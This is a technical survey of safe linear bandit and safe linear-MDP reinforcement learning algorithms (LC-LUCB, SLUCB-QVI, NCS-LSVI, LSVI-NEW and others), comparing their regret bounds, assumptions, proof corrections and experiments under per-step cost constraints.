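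Regret(K) = Õ( (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · d√K )

Without a constraint, the regret rate is d√K, so the safety constraint multiplies it by a factor that depends on the known action x₀. A small slack adds little regret if x₀ already earns close to the maximum reward. The same argument extends to episodes with many steps in SLUCB-QVI, the first algorithm in the next section.

LC-LUCB doesn't need c₀ and r₀ in advance. It can play x₀ repeatedly until it has a good enough estimate of the slack, τ − c₀, which takes on the order of 1/(τ − c₀)² rounds. A similar procedure from 2020 takes between 8ℓ/(τ − c₀)² and 32ℓ/(τ − c₀)² trials, where ℓ = 2 log K. For K = 1,000,000 rounds and a slack of 0.5, that is about 880 to 3,500 trials. With a slack of 0.05, it is about 88,000 to 354,000, or up to about a third of the run.

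The optimistic reward is easy to maximize when the action set consists of finitely many lines starting at x₀. It is convex along each line, so its maximum there lies at x₀ or at the farthest certified point. The learner finds that point on each line and compares the results. For a general convex set, the maximization can be intractable.

### From K^(2/3) to √K

The first results for this problem had a worse rate. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studied a version where reward and cost depend on the same unknown vector through a known matrix, and the learner observes only the reward. Its algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first plays random actions from a small region around the origin, which the learner knows is safe because it has a bound on the vector's length. The algorithm then builds a pessimistic safe set and chooses optimistically within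 it, without enlarging the bonus.

The length of the first phase depends on the distance Δ between the cost of the *best* safe action and the limit. If Δ is positive and the learner knows it, order log K/Δ² random actions are enough to certify x⋆, after which ordinary optimism works and regret is Õ(√K). If Δ is zero or unknown, the guarantee weakens to Õ(K^(2/3)). A first phase of n rounds adds up to order n regret and leaves an error of about 1/√n in every later round, for a total of n + K/√n, which is smallest at about n = K^(2/3). Over a million rounds, K^(2/3) is ten times √K.

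Δ is easy to confuse with the safety slack τ − c₀, especially because Amani and colleagues call Δ the "safety gap", a name Pacchiano and colleagues later gave to the slack. The slack describes the known action, whereas Δ describes the best safe action, x⋆. When the action set is convex, assuming that Δ is positive is very restrictive. Suppose x⋆ lies strictly below the limit and some unsafe action earns more. Moving a short way from x⋆ towards that action would raise the reward while keeping the cost below the limit, so x⋆ would not be the best safe action. Hence Δ can be positive only if no action, safe or unsafe, earns more than x⋆. The √K guarantee therefore applies only when the constraint does not reduce the best achievable reward, and the K^(2/3) guarantee covers the cases where it does.

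*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) obtains a regret rate of √K log K by mixing known safe actions with exploratory ones. Its safety constraint is a minimum on the expected reward. The action with the highest expected reward satisfies this constraint if any action does, so safety and reward don't conflict.

The enlarged bonus comes from *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020; published 2021). Its algorithm, OPLB, has regret Õ(d√K/(τ − c₀)), whether or not the constraint is binding. But OPLB limits the mean cost of a randomized policy, not that of each action the policy draws, so the learner may randomize between an action whose mean cost is below τ and one whose mean cost is above it, as in the coin-flip example of the previous section.

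Randomizing has a technical advantage because mixing x₀ with another action always gives a line of policies between them, even when the action set doesn't contain the line between the two actions. OPLB's method therefore also works for A separate arms, where zero violation on each action is impossible, and its regret is Õ(√(AK)/(τ − c₀)). The 2024 paper extends the argument to a limit on each action, but this requires the action set to be star-convex.

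Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible reward vector at random instead of adding a bonus, also achieved regret of order √K in 2019. Pacchiano and colleagues report that Moradipari and colleagues' method has regret of order d^(3/2)√K/τ when the known safe action is the zero vector with cost 0. LC-LUCB's bound is smaller by a factor of √d. In simulations with ten features and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, LC-LUCB had lower regret at every limit. Learning was slowest at 0.2, as the theory predicts, since the slack equals the limit when c₀ = 0. The problems were synthetic and the results were averaged over ten runs, so they illustrate the bounds but don't show how well the methods would work in a real application.

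### How much of the price is unavoidable

Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, up to constants, no algorithm can guarantee regret below

max{ d√K, (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)² }

The second term comes from the trials needed to tell whether an arm is safe. The proof of the 2020 version for separate arms compares two problems that differ in the cost of one arm. In one problem, the cost is above the limit by twice the slack, and in the other it is below the limit by the slack. The learner needs on the order of 1/(τ − c₀)² trials of this arm to distinguish the problems, and it loses reward on every trial in the problem where the arm's cost is above the limit. If the slack is as small as 1/√K, the second term is of order K unless r₀ is close to 1, so the learner can't do much better than repeat its known action.

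The upper and lower bounds are still far apart. With a million rounds, five features, a slack of 0.01 and r₀ = 0, the lower bound is about 10,000 and LC-LUCB's upper bound is about 500,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Chen and colleagues cite the 2020 result as proof that regret must depend inversely on the size of the known safe region. That result proves this only for the term that doesn't grow with K, so whether such a factor must multiply √K remains an open question here, as it did in the previous section.

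*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) improves the regret bounds for action sets made of finitely many lines and for problems whose solutions are well separated. The paper also gives an algorithm that matches earlier guarantees and performs better in its experiments, and it extends the approach from linear to convex constraints.

A √K term in the regret is unavoidable even in problems that look easy. Suppose an action is a single number x between 0 and 1, its reward is x, and its cost is μx, with μ unknown and larger than τ. The best safe action is x⋆ = τ/μ. After k rounds the learner knows μ only to within about 1/√k, so to be sure its action is safe, it must stay about that far below x⋆. Over K rounds these losses add up to order √K. If the learner knew μ, it could play x⋆ from the start and have no regret.

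Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems in which every wrong corner of the action set is clearly worse or clearly unsafe. On at least one such problem, every algorithm has either regret or cumulative positive violation of order at least √K, although its regret could be logarithmic if it knew the constraints. An algorithm with zero violation must therefore have regret of order at least √K on that problem.

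Their own algorithm, DOSLB, makes the opposite choice. It is optimistic about both reward and cost, and plays the most promising action that might still be safe. It needs no known safe action. In the one-number example it would tend to overshoot x⋆ slightly instead of stopping short. Under mild conditions its regret is of order log²K, even though the measure doesn't let rounds with unusually high reward offset bad ones. Its cumulative positive violation is Õ(√K). If only the excess beyond some fixed tolerance ε > 0 counts, the violation also falls to order log²K. (The paper later took the title *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*.)

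Chen and colleagues argue that many real limits can tolerate this, because a liver-function score slightly past its threshold is hardly different from one slightly inside it, and engineers build in margins. The argument is convincing for small overshoots late in learning, when the intervals are narrow. It is much weaker at the start, when the learner has ruled out almost no doses as unsafe and an optimistic choice can far exceed the limit.

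## Unsafe actions but no unsafe states: SLUCB-QVI

In an episode with many steps, unlike in a bandit, a choice also affects which state comes next, and the learner has to be safe there too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, ICML 2021) gave the first regret bound for linear MDPs with an unknown cost and a limit on every step. Its algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, guarantees zero violation. It combines LSVI-UCB, the standard algorithm for linear MDPs without a constraint, with the pessimistic action set and enlarged bonus of safe linear bandits.

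### What the learner knows at the start

Rewards, costs and transitions are all linear in the same d features. The mean cost is c_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h⟩. The learner knows φ but not μ_h, and observes a noisy cost after each action.

In every state s, the learner also knows a safe action a₀(s) and its mean cost c₀(s), which is strictly below τ. (This cost may vary from step to step, but the notation here omits this.) An appendix to the paper treats the case where the learner must estimate c₀(s). Finally, the feature vectors of the actions available in each state must form a star-convex set around the feature vector of a₀(s).

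Knowing a safe action in every state is a much stronger assumption than knowing one in a bandit, because it gives the learner a backup policy that works from any state, including those it has never seen. A warehouse robot that can always stop may have such a policy. The assumption rules out states where every available action leads to a crash, as when a car is five metres from a wall at high speed.

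### Why each step can be handled separately

The recursion for the safe subgraph shows what this assumption achieves. After the last step, every state counts as safe. Suppose every state at step h+1 is safe. Then no action at step h can lead to an unsafe state, and the set of safe actions reduces to

Act_h(s) = { a : c_h(s, a) ≤ τ }

This set contains a₀(s), so every state at step h is also safe. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to step 1, so there are no dead-end states. LSVI-NEW was later designed to handle such states.

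The learner can therefore be safe without knowing anything about the transitions. It only has to check the cost of its next action, because a₀ will be available in whatever state follows. In the two-step trap example, the trap would need to have a safe action, and b would then be safe.

This also preserves the standard induction argument for optimism, which works one state at a time. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023), which introduced LSVI-NEW, explains that optimism can be achieved in every state when only actions can be unsafe, but fails when different policies can reach completely different states.

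### How the algorithm certifies actions

Before each episode, SLUCB-QVI works backwards from step H. In each state it evaluates, it first finds the actions it can certify as safe.

Let φ₀ be the feature vector of a₀(s) and x the feature vector of some other action. The algorithm splits x into a part along φ₀ and a part x⊥ perpendicular to it:

x = t·φ₀ + x⊥, with t = ⟨x, φ₀⟩ / ‖φ₀‖²

Because cost is linear, it splits in the same way:

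⟨x, μ_h⟩ = t·c₀(s) + ⟨x⊥, μ_h⟩

The learner knows the first term exactly and has to estimate only the second. For each earlier observation j at step h, with observed cost C_j, it subtracts the known part t_j·c₀(s) and fits what remains by least squares:

μ̂ = A⁻¹ Σ_j (C_j − t_j·c₀(s))·x_j⊥, with A = λI + Σ_j x_j⊥ x_j⊥ᵀ

The constant λ > 0 keeps the matrix A invertible when there is little data. The observations may come from any state, since all states share the same μ_h. But the projection depends on the current state, so the algorithm repeats the calculation for each state it evaluates.

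The certified set contains the actions whose pessimistic cost is within the limit:

A_h^k(s) = { a : t·c₀(s) + ⟨x⊥, μ̂⟩ + β√(x⊥ᵀA⁻¹x⊥) ≤ τ }

For the known safe action, t = 1 and x⊥ = 0, so its pessimistic cost is exactly c₀(s) and the action always belongs to the set. The projection is there to guarantee this. If the algorithm estimated the whole cost by regression, a₀(s) would also have a confidence interval. With few data that interval would be wide, and the algorithm might fail to certify any action.

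A small example shows how the certified set grows. Suppose a₀ has features (1, 0) and cost 0.1, another action has features (0, 1) and cost 0.4, and the limit is 0.5. Take β = 4 and λ = 1. With no data, the learner can certify points up to about a tenth of the way from a₀ to the other action. Suppose it always plays the farthest certified point and, for simplicity, that its estimate μ̂ is exact from then on. It then reaches the halfway point after about 660 plays and certifies the other action after about 2,800. Progress speeds up because playing points farther from a₀ gives more information about the unknown part of the cost. A learner that also used the fact that costs never exceed 1 could start faster, safely going 44 percent of the way at once.

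### Optimistic values over certified actions

The second half of the calculation is value iteration as in LSVI-UCB, with two changes. The algorithm regresses each observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state on the features φ, which gives a weight vector w_h^k. It then sets

Q_h^k(s, a) = min{ ⟨φ(s, a), w_h^k⟩ + κ_h(s)·β√(φ(s, a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(s, a)), H }

V_h^k(s) = max of Q_h^k(s, a) over a in A_h^k(s)

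κ_h(s) = 1 + 2H / (τ − c₀(s))

SLUCB-QVI makes two changes. It takes the maximum only over certified actions, and it multiplies the bonus by κ_h(s). During the episode, the learner plays the certified action with the largest Q_h^k in each state.

The multiplier has the same form as the one in LC-LUCB and compensates for the same loss, which comes from stopping short of the best safe action. The bandit argument still applies because the optimal action-value in a linear MDP is linear in φ. The best safe action and the known safe action differ in value by at most 1 in a bandit, but the difference can be as large as H in an episode, because one choice may affect all the remaining reward. Replacing 1 with H in the bandit's multiplier gives κ_h(s).

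The number of value evaluations grows quadratically with the number of episodes. Before episode k, the regression at each step uses the value of every next state from the k − 1 earlier episodes, so the whole run takes about HK²/2 evaluations, or 500 million for K = 10,000 and H = 10. Each evaluation requires a separate projection and a separate maximization over a certified set. As in the bandit problem, this maximization can be hard for some action sets.

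### The regret bound and the factor that tables leave out

With high probability, SLUCB-QVI satisfies the limit at every step of every episode, and its regret is

Regret(K) = Õ( κ√(d³H³T) )

where T = HK and, as Amani and colleagues define it, κ is the largest value of 2H/(τ − c₀(s)) + 1 over all states and steps.

The rate follows from summing the bonuses. At each step of the episode, the factors √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) sum to order √(dK) over K episodes. Each bonus also includes the factor κβ, where β is of order dH. Summing over the H steps gives a total of order κ·dH·H·√(dK) = κ√(d³H⁴K).

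The factor H in β reflects the range of the values that the regression has to predict. Part of the factor d arises because these values are estimated from the same data that the regression uses, so the proof has to cover every value function the algorithm could produce. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints in Non-Convex Feature Spaces*, found an error in this step of the 2021 proof. Their repair adds a factor that grows only like the square root of log(1/slack).

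Comparison tables in later papers list the regret of SLUCB-QVI as Õ(√(d³H⁴K)). That is the rate of LSVI-UCB without a constraint, so the tables make safety look free. They leave out κ, which contains both the horizon and the slack. Writing κ out gives

Regret(K) = Õ( (1 + 2H/(τ − c₀)) · √(d³H⁴K) )

where τ − c₀ now stands for the smallest slack in any state at any step. Since the slack is at most 1, the second term in the brackets is always the larger one, and the bound is of order √(d³H⁶K)/(τ − c₀).

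The factor κ is large even in small problems. With H = 10, it is 41 when the slack is 0.5 and 401 when the slack is 0.05. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound falls below the trivial bound of HK only after κ²d³H² episodes. With five features, that is 12,500 episodes without the constraint, about 21 million with a slack of 0.5, and about 2 billion with a slack of 0.05.

The abstract describes the regret as "nearly matching that of state-of-the-art unsafe algorithms" and calls κ a constant that characterizes the safety constraints. The rates match in d and K, but they match in H only if one treats κ as a constant, and by definition κ changes with the horizon.

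The bound looks pessimistic in two ways. A single state with a tight safe action determines κ, even if the learner rarely visits that state. κ also uses H to bound the difference in value between the best safe action and a₀, however good a₀ is. It has no term like the 1 − r₀ in LC-LUCB's bound, although a learner with a smaller bound on this difference could use it in place of H.

### What goes wrong without star-convexity

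Amani and colleagues justify the star-convexity assumption with an example that has one state, one step and two actions. The first action, which is known to be safe, has features (1, 0), and the second has features (0, 1). The reward and cost vectors are both (0, 1), so the first action has reward and cost 0, and the second has reward and cost 1. With the limit set to τ = 2, both actions are safe and the second is better. But the learner finds out nothing about the second coordinate of the cost vector by playing the first action. If it can't play any point between the two, it can never certify that the second is safe, so it plays the first in all K episodes and its regret is K.

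The numbers in the example are slightly wrong. Costs in the paper's model lie between 0 and 1, so a limit of 2 can't be broken, and a learner that used this fact could try the second action at once. The argument still works with a limit of 0.5 and a second action whose cost is either 0.4 or 0.6. The known action produces the same observations in both cases, so a learner that guarantees zero violation when the cost is 0.6 must also avoid the second action when the cost is 0.4, and its regret is then 1 per episode.

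Star-convexity lets the learner make progress again. If the learner can also play (0.5, 0.5), the cost there is half that of the second action, so it is at most 0.5 and safe in both cases. By playing it repeatedly, the learner can find out whether the second action costs 0.4 or 0.6.

Star-convexity is weaker than convexity because it requires only the line segments from the safe action to each other action, not those between every pair of actions. It still excludes every problem with finitely many actions, such as moving left, right, up or down, unless all actions in a state have the same features.

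### The randomized version

RSLUCB-QVI drops star-convexity by allowing randomized policies. At each step the learner chooses a probability distribution over actions, and the limit applies to the average cost under that distribution:

E_{a ∼ π_h(s)} [ c_h(s, a) ] ≤ τ

Mixing a₀(s) with another action, as OPLB does in the bandit problem, provides the line segment between the two, which the action set may not contain. The regret bound is again Õ(κ√(d³H³T)).

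This rule is stricter than a budget on the expected total cost, since the average must be within the limit in each state and at each step. But a low-cost action can offset a high-cost one at the same step, so RSLUCB-QVI doesn't have the zero-violation guarantee of SLUCB-QVI. With τ = 0.1 and a safe action of cost 0, the learner is allowed to play an action of cost 1 with probability 0.1 at every step. If it does, it has a 65 percent chance of playing that action at least once in ten steps.

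In the two-action example, RSLUCB-QVI can play the second action half the time from the start, because the average cost is then at most 0.3 in either case. But if the second action costs 0.6, it exceeds the limit of 0.5 each time the learner draws it.

The benchmark for regret changes too. In the case of 0.6, the best safe randomized policy plays the second action with probability 5/6 and earns 0.83 per episode, while the best safe deterministic policy earns 0. The two algorithms have the same regret bound, but their regret is relative to policies whose rewards may differ widely.

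### The experiments

Amani and colleagues tested SLUCB-QVI on randomly generated linear MDPs with five features, three steps per episode and a limit of 0.5, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They compared it with two versions of LSVI-UCB. The first, which was given the cost vector in advance and chose only safe actions from the start, earned more reward per episode than SLUCB-QVI. The second was not given the cost vector and maximized the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost. Raising the multiple reduced violations but also the reward, while SLUCB-QVI had no violations.

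They tested RSLUCB-QVI on Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which the learner crosses a grid, here 10 by 10, to reach a goal without entering a danger square. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slipped sideways otherwise. Because each square has only four actions, the problem isn't star-convex. The safety constraint limited each move's probability of leading into a danger square to 0.1, and the learner knew one safe move for every square. Over ten episodes of 1,000 steps, RSLUCB-QVI performed about as well as CISR did with episodes of 10,000 steps. CISR is a method from 2020 in which a teacher intervenes when the learner gets close to danger.

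This experiment defines cost so that a dangerous state becomes a costly action. That works because the learner can avoid each danger square by choosing well on the square before it. But a limit of 0.1 per move permits a lot of danger. A learner that took the full permitted risk on each of 20 moves would have an 88 percent chance of entering a danger square without breaking the constraint.

The result also can't confirm the regret bound. With H = 1,000 and a slack of at most 0.1, κ is at least 20,001. Even with a single feature, the regret bound would fall below the trivial bound HK only after about 400 trillion episodes, and the experiment ran for only ten episodes. If the algorithm learned a good route in that time, it did so far faster than the regret bound guarantees.

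## Safe actions that are not connected: NCS-LSVI

A car reaches an intersection while another car approaches on the main road. It can creep forward and let the other car pass, or accelerate and merge ahead of it. Both manoeuvres are safe, but a speed in between could cause a collision. Roknilamouki and colleagues use this example to show how star-convexity fails in practice, because the straight line from the slow manoeuvre to the fast one passes through actions the car must not take. Their algorithm, NCS-LSVI (Non-Convex Safe Least Squares Value Iteration), extends SLUCB-QVI to such problems and keeps the earlier algorithm's zero-violation guarantee.

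The unknown cost can't rule out the speeds in between. Cost is linear in the features, so an action halfway between two others has the average of their costs, and is within the limit if both of them are. The learner must therefore be given the obstacle in advance, as a gap in the set of available actions. It learns some other cost, such as how far the car drifts towards the edge of its lane.

The rest of the setting is the same as for SLUCB-QVI, including the known safe action a₀(s) in every state. Roknilamouki and colleagues set the cost of a₀(s) to 0, so the safety slack is τ. If a₀(s) has a known positive cost c₀, τ − c₀ replaces τ in everything below.

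### Why the proof has to count value functions

The algorithm estimates an action's value by regression on the values V(s') of the states that followed similar actions in the past. The error is easy to bound if V was fixed before the data were collected, because each V(s') is then its expected value plus noise, and the noise averages out. But the algorithm computes V from the same episodes that supplied the next states. In an extreme case, V could be 1 on the next states in the data and 0 everywhere else. With continuous states, its average over the data would be 1, while its expected value at the next visit would be 0.

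The standard solution is to prove the error bound for every function that the algorithm could produce. If there are M such functions and the bound fails for each with probability at most δ/M, it holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Covering all M functions loosens the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on M only through its logarithm.

Since there are infinitely many possible functions, the proof works with a finite list, chosen so that every possible V is within ρ of some entry in every state. The length of the shortest such list is the *covering number*. If M now stands for this number, the regression error after k episodes is at most of order

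( H√(d log k + log(M/δ)) + kρ ) · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)

Choosing ρ = dH/k keeps the second term in the brackets at dH.

For LSVI-UCB, the algorithm without a safety constraint, the covering number is manageable. A vector of d numbers and a matrix of d² numbers determine each estimate of Q, and a list that covers all of them has log M of order d², up to logarithms. Taking the square root gives a bonus width β of order dH. A list that covers Q also covers V, because

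|max_a Q(s, a) − max_a Q'(s, a)| ≤ max_a |Q(s, a) − Q'(s, a)|

This inequality requires both maxima on the left to be over the same set of actions.

### The correction to SLUCB-QVI

SLUCB-QVI maximizes Q over the certified actions, a set that changes with the data. Two value functions with the same Q can therefore differ widely if their certified sets differ. Amani and colleagues' proof used the covering lemma for LSVI-UCB, which assumes a fixed action set. Roknilamouki and colleagues identify this as the error in Amani and colleagues' Theorem 2, on which the regret bound depends.

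They repair the proof with what they call objective–constraint decomposition. Let V₁ be the maximum of Q₁ over a certified set A₁, and V₂ the maximum of Q₂ over A₂. Define a third function V₃ as the maximum of Q₁ over A₂. Then

|V₁(s) − V₂(s)| ≤ |V₁(s) − V₃(s)| + |V₃(s) − V₂(s)|

V₃ and V₂ use the same action set, so the inequality for maxima applies to the last term. Star-convexity helps with the difference between V₁ and V₃, which use the same Q but different action sets.

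Suppose the cost estimates behind the two sets are so close that no action's pessimistic cost differs by more than η. An action in A₁ then has a pessimistic cost of at most τ + η under the second estimate. Going only a fraction α = τ/(τ + η) of the way from a₀(s) to that action gives an action with a pessimistic cost of at most α(τ + η) = τ, which therefore belongs to A₂. With η = 0.001, the learner has to move back by only 0.2 percent of the distance if the slack is 0.5, and by about 2 percent if it is 0.05. The loss in value is proportional to the distance moved back, so a small change in the cost estimate can cause only a small change in V.

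A smaller slack therefore calls for a finer list, which adds a term of order d² log(1/τ) to log M. The corrected bonus width is

β₁ = c · dH√(log(dK/(τδ)))

for some constant c. With five features, a million episodes, δ = 0.05 and a slack of 0.05, including τ in the logarithm makes the bonus about 8 percent wider. The earlier rate therefore survives, with an extra factor of √(log(1/τ)). Strictly speaking, the new theorem covers NCS-LSVI without its first phase, which differs slightly from SLUCB-QVI, but the argument about moving back towards a₀(s) works for SLUCB-QVI's certified sets too.

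### What a gap does to the count

If the action set has a gap, moving back slightly may lead to an action outside the set. Roknilamouki and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. The states are the numbers 1 to S, each action a lies in [0, 1/3] or [2/3, 1], and Q(s, a) = a. The cost is μ·s·a for some unknown μ.

Let the limit be 0.5. If μ = 0.75/100, action 2/3 has cost 0.505 in state 101, so the best safe action there is 1/3. If μ = 0.75/101, action 2/3 has cost exactly 0.5 and is allowed. Changing μ by less than 0.0001 therefore doubles the value of state 101. More generally, for any two states i < j, the value functions for μ = 0.75/i and μ = 0.75/j differ by at least 1/3 in state j. No entry in the list can be less than 1/6 away from both, so the list needs at least S entries.

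This is less serious than it sounds when the number of states is finite, because the error bound depends on M only through log M, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. With a continuous range of states, however, the covering number is infinite and the proof fails.

The regression may still work. In this example V never increases with s, and for independent samples the averages of all such functions converge uniformly to their expected values, even though no finite list covers them. The convergence of an empirical distribution function to the true one is a familiar case. The example rules out one method of proof, but another might work without a separate exploration phase.

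### Exploring close to the safe action

NCS-LSVI restores the covering argument by first learning the cost so accurately that gaps can do little harm. For this it replaces star-convexity with the *Local Point Assumption*, which has two parts:

1. In every state, the available actions include all those whose features lie within a distance ε of the features of a₀(s), where ε < τ/√d.
2. From any action with a cost between τ − ι and τ, the learner can move in a straight line towards a₀(s) until the cost has fallen to τ − ι, without meeting a gap.

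The distance in the first part applies only to directions in which features can differ. The transition probabilities for any action add up to 1, so in a linear MDP all feature vectors lie in a (d − 1)-dimensional hyperplane.

The action set may have gaps of any shape elsewhere. But the assumption is not always weaker than star-convexity. For example, a few lines that meet at the safe action form a star-convex set, but the set contains no full neighbourhood around that action. Problems with finitely many actions generally fail both conditions. The second part of the assumption is hard to check in advance because it depends on the true cost, which the learner doesn't know.

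At every step of the first K' episodes, the learner picks a random action at distance exactly ε from a₀(s). These actions are certain to be safe, because their cost is at most ε√d, which is less than τ. Repeating a₀(s) would be useless because its cost is already known.

The car tries only slow manoeuvres in this phase, but it can learn the cost of fast ones from them because the random deviations cover every direction in which features can differ, and the same cost vector applies on both sides of the gap.

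The theorem requires a first phase of

K' ≥ max{ (8d/ε²) · log(dH/δ), (2d/ε²) · (16β₂²/ι² − 1) }

where β₂, the factor in the cost interval, is of order √d. The factor 1/ε² arises because the learner draws conclusions about distant actions from small deviations, which magnifies the noise by about 1/ε. The factor 1/ι² comes from the accuracy it needs.

After the first phase, the pessimistic cost of every action is at most ι/2 above its true cost. With τ = 0.5 and ι = 0.1, the learner can certify any action with a cost of up to 0.45, even one it has never tried and can't reach without crossing a gap. It may still be unable to certify actions with costs between 0.45 and 0.5, and for these the second part of the assumption provides a line along which to move back. Small changes in the cost estimate again cause only small changes in V, so the same decomposition works.

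This reasoning depends heavily on the cost being exactly linear. Suppose the linear model is off by 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 from the safe action. If the error grows in proportion to distance, it is 0.1 at a distance of 1, enough to make an unsafe manoeuvre look safe. SLUCB-QVI also relies on linearity, but it usually moves outwards in small steps and collects data as it goes. An algorithm that jumps across a gap cannot test its prediction before trying the manoeuvre.

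### The regret bound

In the second phase, NCS-LSVI works much like SLUCB-QVI. It represents each action by the difference x between its features and those of a₀(s), so the cost interval has zero width at a₀(s). This difference replaces SLUCB-QVI's projection, and the algorithm needs only one cost regression per step instead of one per state.

The bonus changes too. Instead of enlarging the reward bonus, as SLUCB-QVI does, NCS-LSVI adds a second bonus based on the width of the cost interval:

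bonus = β₁√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) + (2H/τ) · w(s, a), with w(s, a) = β₂√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here A collects the feature differences from past episodes. Let w⋆ be the width at the best safe action. As in the bandit problem, the learner can certify the point a fraction α = τ/(τ + 2w⋆) of the way to this action, or a point closer to it. Stopping at α loses at most (1 − α)H of value. The second bonus at α is (2H/τ)·αw⋆ = (1 − α)H, which offsets this loss, so optimism holds.

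Theorem 5.4 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, every certified set contains only safe actions, at every step of every episode. Since the first phase is safe as well, the learner never violates the constraint. The regret, with the same probability, is

Õ( (1 + 1/τ) · √(log(1/τ) · d³H⁴K) + 1/(ε²ι²) )

The theorem as printed has an extra factor of H in its main term, but the bound at the end of its proof lacks it and matches this rate.

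Summing the two bonuses separately in the proof gives a sharper bound than the headline result: √(d³H⁴K) for the first bonus and √(d²H⁴K)/τ for the second, up to logarithms. SLUCB-QVI's bound, which this analysis repairs, contains √(d³H⁶K)/τ, so the term that depends on the slack is now smaller by a factor of H√d. On a star-convex set, NCS-LSVI can skip the first phase. In the earlier example with five features and ten steps, its bound then becomes useful after about 97,000 episodes with a slack of 0.5 and 4.5 million with a slack of 0.05, compared with 21 million and 2 billion for SLUCB-QVI.

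When the safe actions have gaps between them, the first phase can outweigh this gain. It can add as much as K'H to the regret, and the short form 1/(ε²ι²) omits factors of d and H. Even with no noise, β₂ is at least √d. With five features, a slack τ of 0.5 and the largest permitted ε, about 0.22, K' must therefore be at least 1.6 million episodes if ι = 0.1, or about 100,000 if ι = 0.4. Because ε must be below τ/√d and ι below τ, the minimum K' grows like d³/τ⁴. With five features and a slack of 0.05, it is more than 640 million episodes.

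The abstract of the published version, by Roknilamouki and colleagues, gives the √K rate for both kinds of action set but does not mention this extra term. The slides for the conference talk, *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safe Constraints* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues), include the term and list as an open question whether the dependence on 1/(ε²ι²) is fundamental. The lower bound for safe bandits contains a term of order 1/τ² when the known action has cost 0, so a small slack must increase regret, but that bound doesn't explain a fourth power.

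Computation may be another obstacle. Kitamura and colleagues classify the method as computationally efficient, but the learner has to maximize a convex function over an action set with gaps, which can be hard. In their experiments, Roknilamouki and colleagues replaced the continuous actions with a grid, but the size of such a grid grows exponentially with the number of control inputs.

### The driving simulation

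The experiment uses the intersection from the opening example, with three steps per episode. The car has two control inputs, one for each direction of motion, and earns reward for the distance it covers. The best plan is to accelerate and merge first, while the known safe policy keeps the car almost stationary. A separate module, trained beforehand, prevents collisions by removing all first-step actions that would put the combined speed between 1/16 and 1/4. The learner has to find out how its controls affect the car's position in the lane, whose edges are at −0.3 and 1/3.

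Roknilamouki and colleagues set ε = 0.1 and compared first phases of one, 300 and 2,000 episodes. They report sublinear regret with the 2,000-episode first phase and no lane violations in any of the three cases. In a second experiment they removed the other car, which makes the action set star-convex, and skipped the first phase. Regret was again sublinear and the car stayed in its lane. The appendix gives the total number of episodes as 1,000, which can't be right for the run with a 2,000-episode first phase.

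The only comparison is between different lengths of the first phase. According to the lay summary of *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, the system nearly matched the performance of unsafe approaches, but the paper reports no experiment with one. The summary also reports no collisions, but the pre-trained module prevented them, so this is not evidence that the learner can avoid collisions by itself.

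The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. With six features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first of the two conditions on K' alone requires about 28,000 episodes. A finite grid of actions can't contain a full neighbourhood of the safe action. The car's motion also isn't a linear MDP in the chosen features (its position, velocity and controls). In a linear MDP, if two actions have deterministic next states, the action halfway between them leads to each of those states with probability 1/2. The simulated car instead ends up halfway between the two states, at least below its speed limit.

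## Unsafe states and looking ahead: LSVI-NEW

SLUCB-QVI and NCS-LSVI both start with a known safe action in every state, so neither has to deal with dead-end states. Shi, Liang and Shroff aimed to remove this assumption in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (ICML 2023). Earlier work on unsafe states under a per-step limit had assumed deterministic transitions. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, allows random transitions and has the first regret bound for zero violation in this setting.

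The cost now belongs to a whole transition, c_h(s, a, s'), and the limit applies to every transition that an action can cause:

max over s' in Succ_h(s, a) of c_h(s, a, s') ≤ τ

Succ_h(s, a) is the set of states that follow (s, a) with positive probability at step h. The learner takes no action at step H, but states there have their own cost, which must also be within τ. The learner knows the rewards.

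### Why the paper leaves the linear MDP

The paper uses a linear mixture MDP in which the cost is linear in the same features as the transitions:

c_h(s, a, s') = ⟨φ(s, a, s'), μ_h⟩

The learner doesn't know μ_h or the transition vector θ_h, and each has length at most L. Shi and colleagues reject the linear MDP, arguing that any state in it can eventually lead to any other, so no algorithm can avoid the unsafe ones.

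That claim is too broad. Every finite MDP is a linear MDP with one coordinate per state-action pair, including the trap example, where a learner that always plays action a never enters the trap, and the finite problems of Zuo and colleagues, where a safe policy avoids the unsafe states. Some linear MDPs do connect every state to every other, but such a problem has no safe policy under any model if one of its states is unsafe.

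The linear mixture model helps in a different way, by simplifying the analysis of the regression. To predict future value, LSVI-NEW regresses the values V(s') of the states that followed on the sums Σ_{s'} φ(s, a, s')·V(s'). For each past episode, it uses the V computed before that episode began, which can't depend on the states visited during the episode. The noise therefore averages out, and the proof doesn't have to count value functions. This avoids the error that Roknilamouki and colleagues found in the analysis of SLUCB-QVI.

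### Known successors and a known safe route

The learner must know Succ_h(s, a) for every state, action and step, but not the transition probabilities. Shi and colleagues give two reasons. If the set wrongly includes an unsafe state, the learner will never play that action and may lose reward in every episode. If the set omits an unsafe successor, the learner will eventually enter that state.

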